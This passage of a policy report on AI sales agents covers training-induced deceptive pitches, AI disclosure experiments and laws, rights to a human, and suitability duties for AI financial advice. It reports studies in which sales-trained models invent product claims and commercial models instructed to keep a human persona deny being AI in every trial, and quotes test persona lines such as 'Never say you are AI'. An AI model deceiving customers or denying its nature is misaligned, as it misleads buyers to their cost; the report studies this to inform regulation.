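| Qwen, pitches and thoughts | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and thoughts | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

In one case, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material.

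The abstract makes the tradeoff sound more dramatic than it was by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The two figures come from different training methods. Llama's win rate was 6.3 points above 50%, and the 14.0% is a rise from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The checker's results varied by more than that when the researchers ran it three times on the untrained Llama. Qwen had the largest relative rise in misleading pitches but hardly sold any better, which doesn't look like a tradeoff between honesty and sales.

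Still, the pattern held when El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers described by age, income and education instead of a short biography. Misleading pitches became more common in all eight comparisons. The clearest increase was for Llama trained on pitches and thoughts, whose rate of misleading pitches rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. Real people also preferred the trained Llama's pitches, picking them over the untrained version's in 56.2% of 925 choices.

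The simulated customers had no way to discover that a watch case wasn't silicone. Real customers can find out, and a model that learned from returns and complaints as well as sales might avoid false claims like that. This would work less well for pensions, where the customer may not learn the truth for decades.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports a less alarming result. Training a few freely available models to favour the company did not significantly increase how often they deceived people, and training them towards honesty made deception less frequent. Directly rewarding deception made their lies more successful but did not clearly make them lie more often. Counting false statements, as Javo's auditors did, could therefore miss a change in how readily customers believe them.

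Together with Javo's policy scores, these results suggest that the damage depends on what the training rewards, and that firms can prevent much of it. Model suppliers may not prevent it for them. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election campaigning job as unsafe but allowed the sales training.

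## Telling customers they face a machine, and letting them ask for a person

If model suppliers won't police sales training, the simplest protection left is to warn the customer. Lawmakers have mostly begun with AI disclosure, which means telling the customer that the seller is a machine. A firm can do this in one sentence, but a 2019 experiment suggested that it could lose most of its sales by doing so.

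### A phone call about a loan

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to sales calls from a chatbot or a human worker. The calls followed a tight script and offered a loan renewal. According to *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, some customers never heard that the caller was a chatbot, while others heard it at the start, after the conversation, or only after they had bought something.

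When customers weren't told they were talking to a chatbot, it sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. Telling them at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%, to about 81% of what the inexperienced workers sold (4 × 0.203). Customers who were told became curt, their calls were much shorter, and they thought the chatbot knew less and cared less. The result held when the researchers accounted for people who hung up.

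Luo and colleagues attribute customers' refusals to prejudice. The chatbot was just as capable after it said it was a machine, so customers who then turned it down were reacting to the label. On this view, the firm loses a sale and the customer misses out on a useful loan, perhaps a cheaper one, since chatbots save on wages.

But the disclosure also ended a deception. Customers who mistook the caller for a person may have bought partly for that reason, perhaps because they felt rude cutting someone off, and the firm profited from their mistake.

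The sales figures fit both accounts. They show that the chatbot could sell, but not that the loans suited the people who renewed them. Customers who would have done better to pay off the debt benefited if learning that they were talking to a chatbot put them off renewing. Customers may also prefer to deal with a person, and they don't have to justify that to the seller.

Luo and colleagues found that late disclosure reduced the loss of sales, and they present it as a way for firms to limit that loss. But it serves customers poorly, because they learn the truth only after the false belief has influenced them. If disclosure cuts sales by anywhere near 80%, few firms will disclose by choice, since they would lose sales to competitors that didn't. A disclosure rule therefore needs to bind all firms.

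### Is there still a penalty?

More recent evidence suggests a smaller effect. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) tested a voice chatbot on 11,000 truck drivers who use YunYou Freight, a large Chinese truck-sharing platform. Disclosing that the caller was a chatbot reduced the drivers' response rate by about 11%. But answering a dispatcher is a much smaller commitment than renewing a loan, and freight work earns the drivers money.

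The website trial of Javo also suggests that disclosure reduces sales only modestly, since the agent announced in its greeting that it was a machine and still sold as well as human staff, but nobody tested Javo without the announcement.

Leaving customers unsure whether they face a machine can also hurt the seller. *Chatbots in Disguise* describes two lab experiments on complaints to a food delivery platform, in which people dealt with a chatbot, a ChatGPT-based agent, a human, or an agent of undisclosed identity. Only people in the undisclosed group became less satisfied and started to behave strategically. Complaints differ from sales, but a shop that wants repeat business has some reason to tell customers what they are dealing with.

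A policy brief from the Universidade Católica Portuguesa, *When sales agents aren't human* (2025), attributes the loss of trust to "speciesism", a preference for humans over machines. It recommends disclosing before the conversation starts and giving the agent emojis, humour and a personal touch. This is better than disclosing late, but the humanlike style then helps customers forget that they are talking to a machine.

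The most direct test of what a label does comes from politics. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). They gave the chatbot the "facts and evidence" prompt that had worked best in Hackenburg's experiments and chose 60 issues on which people had been fairly easy to persuade. One group saw no disclosure. Another saw a card with the EU's "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout. For a third group, the card also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its goal.

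| What people saw | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No disclosure | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label had practically no effect. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could rule out a change of more than 3.7 points in either direction, and people who saw the label found the chatbot no colder or more manipulative. Of those people, 97.8% remembered the label afterwards. But 98% to 99% of people in every group, including those who saw no label, knew they had talked to an AI.

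This may explain much of the difference from 2019. The people who received the loan calls had little reason to suspect a machine, so they learned something important from the disclosure. Someone typing into a chat window today usually knows already. If that is right, the penalty should persist mainly on the telephone, where a synthetic voice can pass for a person's. Repeating the loan experiment with a modern voice agent would be a good test. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered a trial of a related idea, in which an AI phones people to arrange appointments and gives a reason for using AI at the start of the call.

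### Disclosing the instructions

Quoting the instructions halved the chatbot's influence. The estimated reduction was 6.8 points compared with the label alone (95% interval 4.4 to 9.3). People argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also thought less of the campaign behind the chatbot and wanted stronger penalties for it. Few firms will therefore volunteer this kind of notice.

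This worked much better than disclosing a commercial interest did in the two commercial experiments. The "Sponsored" labels tested by Salvi and colleagues made little measurable difference, and disclosing the bank's interest made none in the study by Greubel and colleagues. The bank's customers knew that it stood to gain but not which fund it was promoting, whereas the people who read the political chatbot's instructions knew which way it would try to sway them and how.

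They also knew that someone had told it to hide its purpose, which alone could make anyone suspicious. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested all this information together, so they can't say how much each part contributed. If a shop's agent has no instructions to conceal anything, its notice would be less damning and might work less well. The researchers also measured opinions rather than purchases. Even so, the bank could easily test a sentence such as "This assistant has instructions to recommend fund A" in its chat window, and this looks more promising than another reminder that the assistant is an AI.

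Any notice of this kind depends on the firm telling the truth about its prompt, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

### The disclosure laws

Existing laws mostly require the weaker notice, and they differ in who has to give it and when.

| Rule | Who must comply | What triggers it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's 2018 bot law | Anyone using a bot online | Intent to mislead people about the bot's identity and to deceive them about the content, to encourage a sale or sway a vote | No liability if the user of the bot discloses it clearly |
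| EU AI Act, Article 50 | The system's provider | Direct interaction with a person | No notice needed if the AI is obvious; some police systems exempt |
| California's AB 1609, from 2027 | Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue | A reasonable person is likely to take the chatbot for a human | Exempts hospitals' health care communications, credit reporting agencies and some utilities |

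California's bot law is the easiest to escape. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), it applies only to someone who intends to mislead people about a bot's identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication. The law may not cover a firm whose agent calls itself "Emma from sales" but accurately describes the refrigerator it is selling, because the firm has deceived the customer only about the agent's identity. The law also defines a bot as an automated online account, which seems to leave out telephone calls like those in the loan experiment.

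Article 50 applies regardless of intent. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list e-commerce chatbots among the systems Article 50 covers. Customers must get the notice by the first interaction, which rules out the late disclosure that worked for the loan company. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, and neither is calling the agent an "assistant". On the telephone, the agent should say what it is, not just play a tone. The Commission also expects reminders during conversations where customers are more likely to be misled, such as those about financial and insurance advice.

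The exception for obvious cases is narrow. It applies only where an average member of the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with a machine, and general awareness that chatbots exist isn't enough. Providers can't rely on it if the audience includes children, elderly people or others for whom the machine is less obvious. An ordinary shop's chatbot will therefore need the notice even if nearly all its customers would have guessed. That seems reasonable, given how little effort the notice takes. However, the guidelines don't bind courts, so judges could read the exception more broadly.

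The EU's Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act just before Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). It postponed many duties for high-risk systems but did not change the chatbot notice requirement. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the only delay within Article 50 gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to the content they generate. Breaches of Article 50 carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (FEDIL's *AI Act update*).

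Maine and Utah also bar chatbots from posing as humans when this could mislead customers, according to Aissist, a company that sells AI customer service. California's separate law on companion chatbots excludes bots that firms use only for customer service, as Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* explains.

Under the Commission's guidelines, AI agents that carry out tasks such as negotiating or concluding contracts must also disclose on whose behalf they act. This would help most with a general assistant that carries sponsored products, because its user may not realise it works for anyone else. It adds little for the bank's customers, who knew whose chatbot they were using.

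EU law on phone sales comes closer to requiring sellers to disclose their intent. A firm that phones a consumer to sell a financial service must make its identity and the commercial purpose of the call clear at the beginning. The same rule could apply to a chat window that opens without the customer asking for it, since the customer may well mistake it for a help desk.

### "Are you a bot?"

A notice at the start that the agent is an AI is of limited use if the agent later denies it. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, instructed three commercial models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7) to keep up a human persona, then asked each of them five questions, such as "Are you an AI?", 20 times each. No model admitted to being an AI in any of the 300 attempts. Newer models may be more honest.

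A firm can cause the same problem by accident. In *Disclosure By Design* (2026), a longer persona description made models less likely to admit to being AI, even when it included no instruction about disclosure. Adding the sentence "Always disclose you are AI when asked" helped an OpenAI model in all the voice tests but only some of the text tests. A model from the voice company Hume improved in text and hardly changed in voice.

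This exposes a weakness in Article 50, which places the duty on the provider. A retailer that has an agent built and runs it under the retailer's own name is a provider. A retailer that uses a vendor's finished agent generally isn't, but it may still write the persona, and a line such as "Always stay in character" could undo the vendor's work to comply. *RealityTest* (2026) uses that instruction, and the blunter "Never say you are AI," to test models in the role of a bank's customer service agent.

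The deploying firm should therefore share the duty, as it would under the CMA's approach in Britain. It should also put the notice where the model can't change it, in a fixed banner on the screen or a recorded sentence at the start of the call.

Customers don't seem to notice much disclosure so far. Aissist cites a 2026 survey by the communications company Twilio in which 81% of brands said their AI identifies itself immediately, while 22% of consumers said it does. Some of the gap may come from customers forgetting or overlooking the notice, but hardly anyone in the political experiment forgot a prominent one.

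### A right to human help with financial services

Some laws go further and let the customer ask for a person. Directive (EU) 2023/2673, adopted in 2023, does this for financial services that consumers buy at a distance. Member states had to apply it from 19 June 2026.

Under the directive, the seller must explain a proposed contract well enough for customers to judge whether it fits their needs and financial situation. The explanation is free, comes before the contract and has to cover:

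- the information that the law requires before any such contract, such as the total price
- the contract's essential characteristics, including any extra services that come with it
- its specific effects on the customer, including what happens after a late or missed payment.

The seller may need to do more than repeat the standard information. If it uses online tools such as chatbots, the customer can also ask for a person before signing, and the seller must provide someone who speaks the language of the standard information. According to the directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, this help should be free and available during business hours. After signing, the right applies only in justified cases, such as a renewal or serious difficulties. In a dispute, the seller must prove it met these duties.

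That last rule could matter a great deal with AI sellers, because a firm can easily keep a transcript of every conversation. A bank would be in a weak position if it couldn't produce one that contained an adequate explanation.

But the right to ask for a person does not apply where another EU law on a particular financial service has its own rules on explanations, which apply instead. The directive names the laws on investments, insurance and mortgages as examples. The bank chatbot that promoted the worse fund would probably fall under investment law, so its customers might have no right to a person under this directive. Consumer credit law has its own right to human intervention, according to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington & Burling. The new directive mainly covers products that no other law does, such as some savings accounts.

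Ireland has put the right into national law. The government missed the December 2025 deadline for passing its rules and had still not published them when the directive took effect (Arthur Cox, 2026). Finance minister Simon Harris signed them on 3 July 2026. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *New rights for financial services consumers introduced* (2026), customers who buy financial products online or over the phone can ask for a person instead of an AI chatbot. The directive itself refers only to "online tools", so it may not cover a voice agent on an ordinary telephone line. Other countries would do well to cover these calls explicitly, since people on the phone are the least likely to know they are talking to a machine.

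Outside financial services, EU law gives consumers no general right to speak to a person. Inside Privacy notes that a chatbot can't be a trader's only contact channel, because consumers must be able to reach the trader directly, quickly and effectively. A phone number on the website may satisfy that rule, but it won't help much if the customer is halfway through a purchase.

### Fifteen minutes in California

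California's AB 1609 covers most kinds of goods and services. The bill Assembly member Rick Chavez Zbur introduced in January 2026 would have required a live representative within five minutes (Office of Assemblymember Rick Chavez Zbur, 2026). The version that became law in September is much softer. From 1 January 2027, a large business must make a good faith effort either to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes of a request or to give them an appointment within one business day.

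According to CalMatters' copy of AB 1609 (2026), the law covers service to prospective customers and the sale of goods, so it applies to AI sales agents too. The committee that reviewed the bill wrote of AI chatbots that "everybody hates them", though it was mostly thinking of people with a complaint.

A business coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce questioned what would count as compliance. In May, it asked how the attorney general could measure or audit a "good faith effort" (CalChamber, 2026). The final law accepts "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" that aim at compliance, which still leaves much open to dispute. In June, the coalition asked whether any live representative would do or only one who could resolve the issue. The law defines a customer service agent as a person who provides service or support but doesn't specify how much authority that person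 needs, so a firm could apparently comply by connecting customers to someone who can't resolve their issue.

Enforcement is fairly weak as well. Only public prosecutors can bring a case, and the penalty is up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The larger penalty is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest business covered. These penalties are a serious threat only if prosecutors can count each customer as a separate violation. The law may still change what firms buy. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building transfers to a person into their AI products.

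### Which sellers should have to comply?

Every company that sells through an AI agent should have to tell customers so, whatever its size. California's $500 million threshold makes sense for a duty to keep staff available, but a corner shop can display a one-sentence notice as easily as an airline can. An agent should also never deny being a machine to a customer who sincerely asks. If customers are prejudiced against machines, a firm can respond with a better price or better service instead of lying.

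The case for a universal right to a person is weaker, because staff cost money. The amount depends on how many customers ask. One of Aissist's clients normally passed 2.77% of conversations to staff, and 19.44% during an outage. Using the Javo trial's figures of $0.06 for an AI conversation and $3.40 for a human one, the average cost would be:

normal day: $0.06 + 2.77% × $3.40 = about $0.15

outage: $0.06 + 19.44% × $3.40 = about $0.72

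Both are far below $3.40, so a large firm could offer customers a person and still save most of the money. Demand might grow if firms had to advertise the option. In a survey of 594 consumers quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. If 81% did ask for a person, the average cost would rise to about $2.81, but people often say in surveys that they would wait and then don't.

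A two-person business can't spread the cost in this way, because somebody has to be free when the customer asks. It still seems sensible to require sellers of any size to have a person available for loans, insurance, investments and other contracts where a mistake is expensive or hard to undo. For a book or a refrigerator, a phone number and a next-day reply should normally be enough.

Reaching a person doesn't protect customers from being sold to. In the fund experiment, human advisers with a small bonus at stake also steered investors towards the worse fund, though less effectively than the chatbot did. The person who joins the chat under the EU directive also acts for the seller, but may understand an unusual problem or notice that the customer is confused.

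The wait also needs a rule. A customer who asks for a person on Monday evening may get an appointment for Tuesday afternoon, and neither the directive nor AB 1609 stops the AI agent from trying to close the sale in the meantime. The agent should have to stop selling once the customer asks for a person, unless the customer chooses to go on. Otherwise a firm could offer an appointment to everyone who asks and still complete most of the sales before an employee speaks to them.

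## The duty to recommend only what suits the customer

Customers can know they are talking to a machine, or get through to a person, and still buy something that doesn't suit them. A suitability duty applies to the recommendation itself. It is most developed in finance, where customers often can't tell whether a product was right for them until years later.

### What the rules require

The classic American version comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees US brokerage firms. Under FINRA's *2111. Suitability*, firms and their brokers must make a reasonable effort to learn nine things about a customer: age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, liquidity needs (how soon the customer may need cash) and risk tolerance. They may leave one out only if they document why it is irrelevant.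 The rule has three parts:

- Reasonable-basis suitability: the broker must understand the product and have good reason to believe that it suits at least some investors.
- Customer-specific suitability: the broker must have good reason to believe that it suits this customer.
- Quantitative suitability: a series of trades must not be excessive taken together, even if each one makes sense alone.

The broker also needs good reason to believe that the customer can afford the commitment, and can't disclaim any of these responsibilities. A "This is not advice" notice under the chat window would therefore not protect a firm whose agent then recommends a fund.

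For recommendations to households, a stricter rule replaced Rule 2111 in June 2020. eCFR's *Regulation best interest* requires brokers to act in the customer's best interest and not to put their own interest first. It keeps the three parts of the older rule but replaces "suitable" with "in the best interest". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote the regulation, and its staff guide, *Regulation Best Interest* (2019), tells brokers to consider reasonable alternatives that their own firm offers, although they don't have to recommend the cheapest.

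Requiring brokers to compare a product with its alternatives closes a large gap in a plain suitability test. If an index fund suits a customer, a fund that holds the same shares and charges twice as much arguably suits that customer too. But a broker who has to compare the two will find the more expensive fund hard to defend.

In the European Union, the MiFID II directive requires firms that give investment advice or manage portfolios to ask about the client's knowledge and experience, finances, ability to bear losses, objectives and risk tolerance. A firm that can't get this information may not recommend anything. Before the sale, the firm must give a retail client a written statement of how the advice suits them. Under the directive's detailed rules, the firm is no less responsible when an automated system gives the advice. For many of these customers, the duty to recommend only what suits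 them is the main protection, because the new EU right to a human explanation generally doesn't cover investments.

The Insurance Distribution Directive covers even sellers that give no advice. They must identify the customer's "demands and needs" and may propose only a contract consistent with them. The UK's Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, also applies when a firm makes no recommendation. It requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, which includes acting in good faith and avoiding foreseeable harm. The UK also kept its own version of the MiFID suitability rules.

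| Rule | Who must comply | What the seller must find out | What triggers the duty | Records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA Rule 2111 | Brokerage firms and their staff | The nine factors | A recommendation that Regulation Best Interest doesn't cover | Reasons for leaving out any factor |
| Regulation Best Interest | Brokerage firms and their staff | The nine factors | A recommendation to a household customer | Information collected and provided, for at least six years after the account closes or the information changes |
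| MiFID II | Investment firms that advise or manage portfolios | Knowledge, finances, ability to bear losses, objectives, risk tolerance | A personal recommendation, whether or not the client asked for it | The suitability statement, and calls and messages about trades for five years |
| Insurance Distribution Directive | Insurers, brokers and most other sellers of insurance | Demands and needs, with more for investment policies | Any proposed contract | The customer's agreement, for investment policies |
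| UK Consumer Duty | Financial firms with retail customers | Whatever they need to know to avoid foreseeable harm | The whole relationship, from product design onwards | Evidence of customer outcomes, with a yearly report to the board |

### How well the duty works on people

Human sellers often recommend bad products when they earn more from selling them. For *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents*, Anagol, Cole and Sarkar (2017) sent mystery shoppers to life insurance agents in India. The agents overwhelmingly recommended policies that combine insurance with savings, which paid them higher commissions. Customers would have done better to buy cheaper insurance that covers a fixed number of years and put the difference in the bank. When a shopper arrived with a mistaken idea of which policy was best, agents tended to go along with it.

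India then required agents to disclose their commissions on one type of policy. Agents became less likely to recommend that type and instead recommended others that paid well and had no disclosure requirement. A rule that covers only some products can shift bad recommendations to the products it doesn't cover.

*Brokers versus Retail Investors* (Egan, 2019) found similar behaviour in the US market for bonds whose repayment depends on a share price. Households often bought the more expensive of two otherwise identical bonds on sale at the same time, and brokers typically earned more for selling it. Egan estimates that giving brokers the same interests as their customers would raise investors' risk-adjusted returns by more than a percentage point.

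American brokers already had a suitability duty at that time, so the duty evidently didn't prevent these sales, though neither study measured how much worse things would have been without it. A stricter duty does appear to change behaviour. In a later study, Egan, Ge and Tang found that sales of high-cost variable annuities, a kind of retirement investment, fell by about half after the US Department of Labor proposed in 2016 to hold brokers to a stricter standard. Rules for AI sellers should therefore require a comparison with better alternatives and address the seller's incentives directly, because asking the customer questions does little if the seller gains by ignoring the answers.

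### When a chat becomes a recommendation

A recommendation triggers most of these duties, but the American rules don't define the term sharply. For FINRA, whether a message counts as a recommendation depends on the facts and circumstances of each case. According to the SEC guide, it depends partly on whether an investor could reasonably see the message as a "call to action", and a message is more likely to count if it is closely tailored to a particular customer.

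Human brokers usually know when they are about to recommend something, but a chat can gradually lead to a recommendation. A customer asks what an index fund is, then which kinds are popular, then which would make sense for someone with two children. *Between the Lines* (Li, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a study at the asset manager BlackRock, tested whether language models could spot investment advice in artificially generated conversations. In some conversations, the advice built up step by step to an explicit recommendation. In others, it emerged from the whole exchange, and no single message would have raised concern. The models did substantially worse on the second kind, even after seeing examples. Another language model had labeled which conversations contained advice, so some of the errors may be disagreements between models.

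A filter that checks one reply at a time, like the one in the Javo trial, could easily miss advice of this kind. The safest approach for a deploying firm is to have its agent ask the suitability questions before it names any product to a customer who has described their circumstances. The agent will sometimes question people who only wanted general information, but the firm won't have to decide afterwards which message went from information to advice.

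General assistants have the same problem, and they name products without being told to sell. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.2 prompts written by ordinary Americans seeking help with saving and investing. Fewer than 3% of the writers named a specific investment by its trading symbol, but 7% of the replies mentioned products from the fund company Vanguard. If an operator starts earning money from such mentions, the duty should probably cover them too.

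### A customer with $3,000

Suppose a customer asks an American broker's chat agent whether the firm's growth fund is a good place for their savings. The fund holds shares, and the firm earns more from it than from its other products. The customer has $3,000 and will need $2,600 of it in ten months for the deposit on a flat, but hasn't told the agent.

The agent may explain what a growth fund is. Before answering the actual question, it must ask:

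- when the customer will need the money, and for what
- what other savings and investments they have, and what they earn, spend and owe
- what they want from the investment, and how much they know about investing
- how they would feel about a loss, and how old they are and how they are taxed, unless the firm has good reason to treat any of these as irrelevant.

The answers about time and cash settle the matter here. If the fund fell by 20%:

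$3,000 × 0.80 = $2,400

The customer would be $200 short of the deposit even if they call themselves an adventurous investor, because being willing to risk a loss doesn't mean they can afford one.

Next, the agent must record the customer's answers and whatever it told them, including the firm's interest in the fund. A good record would also contain the alternatives the agent considered, such as an insured savings account, its reason for the recommendation, and the version of its instructions. *Robo-Advisors Beyond Automation* (2025) calls for "justification logs" of this kind, because without them it is hard to tell whether an opaque model served the client. Regulation Best Interest requires records to name the person responsible for the account "if any", so a firm could leave that field blank for an AI agent. It would be better to require an employee's name.

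The agent must refuse to recommend the growth fund for this money, and it must not describe the fund as safe. It must also refuse to recommend any investment if the customer won't answer the essential questions, and it can't accept "I'll take the risk" as a waiver. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test for AI investment advisers, treats guaranteed returns, coercive marketing and pushing a client towards unsuitable risks as violations that no amount of accuracy or personal attention can offset.

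The customer can still buy the fund without a recommendation. This leaves a loophole, because an agent could praise growth funds until the customer asks to buy one, and the firm could then describe the sale as the customer's own idea. Only a transcript of the whole conversation would show whether the agent had prompted the request.

### Do models ask, and do they listen?

Customers rarely volunteer the information needed to assess suitability. When Choukhmane and colleagues asked people to describe their finances to a model, only 34% gave any amount in dollars, and only 6% mentioned needing ready cash in any of their prompts. GPT-5.2 raised the subject in 84% of its replies, mostly by recommending an emergency fund. A neutral model would probably give the customer with $3,000 some useful warning. But general advice to keep an emergency fund is easy to skim past, and the model can't apply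 it to a deposit the customer hasn't mentioned.

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, tested how well a model finds out what customers want. Each participant played one of three investors, each with three preferences hidden in a short life story. The model questioned the participants and drew up profiles that got 70% of the preferences right on average, compared with 85% for a human expert. It did nearly as well as the expert with the cautious investor and equally well with the one who wanted growth, but it got only 53% right with the risk-taker, when guessing would have scored 50%.

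The participants then discussed four shares with the model and ranked them. The researchers compared each ranking with an expert's, on a scale from −1 for the reverse order to +1 for a perfect match:

| What the model knew about the investor | Match with the expert's ranking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.11 |
| A mostly correct profile | 0.48 |
| A mostly wrong profile | −0.23 |

On these figures, a wrong profile was worse than none, because the model confidently steered people towards shares that didn't suit them. The wrong-profile figure comes from a small group, so it is imprecise. Participants also couldn't reliably tell good advice from bad. They were keener to use an extroverted version of the model than a conscientious one, although their rankings matched the expert's less well after they talked to the extroverted one.

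The study used Llama 3.1 8B, which was small even at the time, and current models should invent fewer preferences. But participants caused some of the errors by confusing terms such as "growth" and "value" shares or by contradicting themselves, and a stronger model will still meet customers who don't understand the question. The study also dealt with tastes in shares and didn't test whether the model would discover that someone can't afford to lose the money.

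Even when a model has all the facts, it may use few of them. Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, gave four OpenAI models 1,000 invented client profiles and asked for a portfolio from 20 products. They then fitted simple statistical models to predict the advice from the profiles, and measured how far it depended on a few factors:

concentration = sum of (each factor's share of the predictive weight)²

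The score is 1 if a single factor decides everything and close to 0 if many factors count equally. GPT-4o scored 0.78 when deciding how much to put in shares. Stated risk tolerance had 88.2% of the weight, which accounts for nearly all of that score (0.882² ≈ 0.78), so the other factors hardly counted. The newer GPT-5.4 gave risk tolerance 55.3% of the weight, which is better but still more than all the other factors combined. Requiring the models to search the web made portfolios more diversified, but for the three newer models it also made different clients' portfolios more alike.

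Relying on one answer is more worrying because people's answers change. In a survey cited in *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), 41% of American households gave a different answer about risk when asked again two years later. Bakshi and colleagues gave seven recent models the details of 800 of these households and changed only the risk answer. Where the two answers differed, the recommended share of stocks moved by 24 to 35 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Asking a model the same question twice moved it by no more than about four points.

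They then tried three remedies. Warning the models that the answer was unreliable made most models' advice steadier, but it also moved the advice for cautious clients towards the middle. The recommended share in stocks for clients who had refused all risk rose from 4% to 22%. Giving the models clients' answers to three more investment questions reduced the swing for most models, but it also made the advice more cautious and more alike across clients. A follow-up question worked far better. In a scripted test with 200 households, asking why the answer had changed cut the unwanted swing from 33.5 points to 1.9, and the models still adjusted their advice fully when the client confirmed a real change. The scripted clients gave perfectly clear replies, so real conversations would go less smoothly. Still, requiring a follow-up question whenever a client's answers conflict seems an obvious step.

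Neither study covers the customer with $3,000. The shortest horizon Ross and Lo gave their clients was one to five years, and Bakshi and colleagues included only households with at least $5,000 in financial assets. The people who most need the protection of a suitability duty are missing from the best evidence on whether models can follow it. Neither study gave the models anything to sell.

A seller can also ask questions for show. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), older robo-advisers, which choose portfolios based on an online questionnaire, asked some questions that had no visible effect on the client's risk category. Many also earned money from their own companies' products. A completed questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a firm has complied with this duty.

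### An incentive rule written for people

Regulators have mostly responded to AI agents by pointing to their existing rules. In its December 2025 annual report, FINRA added a section on generative AI and repeated that its rules are "intended to be technologically neutral" (Greenberg Traurig, 2025). FINRA also discussed the risks of AI agents for the first time in that report (Debevoise, *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). One risk was that an agent might act beyond what its user intended, and FINRA encouraged firms to develop supervision specifically for agents (Deschamps Marquis). A year later, FINRA wanted brokerage firms to tighten their controls on AI for 2027 (Almazora, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, 2026).

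In 2025, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority similarly planned to rely on the Consumer Duty and its existing rules on senior managers' responsibility rather than write new rules for AI.

In 2023 the SEC proposed going further by requiring brokers and advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in technology that puts the firm's interests ahead of investors'. It withdrew the proposal in June 2025. Critics had complained, with some justification, that it was broad enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets.

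The withdrawal left a gap in Regulation Best Interest that a much narrower rule could close. The regulation requires firms to mitigate conflicts that give "a natural person" an incentive to put the seller's interest first. A firm that pays its brokers a bonus for selling the growth fund must therefore mitigate the conflict the bonus creates. A chat agent isn't a natural person, so if the firm writes "favour the growth fund" into the agent's instructions, the duty to mitigate doesn't clearly apply.

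The firm would still have to disclose or eliminate the conflict, and each recommendation would have to serve the customer's best interest. Recommending the growth fund to the customer with $3,000 would therefore break the rule whether a person or an AI did it. But the duty to mitigate is meant to remove the temptation before anyone gets bad advice. Without that duty, the firm can disclose its interest and leave the instruction in place, and the regulator has to find the bad recommendations afterwards. In the fund experiment, that kind of disclosure didn't protect investors at all.

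The SEC could fix this by extending the duty to any instruction, training reward or ranking rule that leads software to favour a product. This would be much narrower than the 2023 proposal because it would cover only the preferences a firm gives its sales agent. Greubel and colleagues suggested a similar change to MiFID II.

### Should it apply to refrigerators?

Most shops have no suitability duty, but ordinary sales law imposes a limited version of one. In the UK, the EU and the US, goods must generally be fit for a particular purpose if the buyer has told the seller about it, although the conditions vary. A customer who tells a shop's agent that the refrigerator must run in an unheated garage may have a claim if the agent recommends one that fails in the cold. An AI sales agent that asks good questions will collect many more such purposes than a web page does, and it keeps a record of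 them. But this rule doesn't require the shop to consider whether the customer needs such a large refrigerator or can afford it.

EU law exempts many retailers that sell cheap breakdown cover with their goods from its rules on selling insurance, but the insurer must still make sure that somebody considers the customer's demands and needs before proposing the policy.

The best argument for extending the duty is that questioning each customer no longer costs too much. A shop could hardly afford to have an employee interview everyone who wanted a kettle. Bakshi and colleagues paid $59.88 for the 28,000 model replies in their main test of follow-up questions, or about a fifth of a cent each, so nine questions would cost about two cents. Agents like Javo already ask questions because it helps them sell, and a firm that has the answers can hardly object that using them for the customer's benefit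 is too much trouble.

But questions that are easy for the seller to ask still take up the customer's time. In the study by Takayanagi and colleagues, the model typically needed more than five minutes to learn about three preferences. People might accept that when choosing a mortgage, and perhaps a refrigerator, but few would when choosing a paperback.

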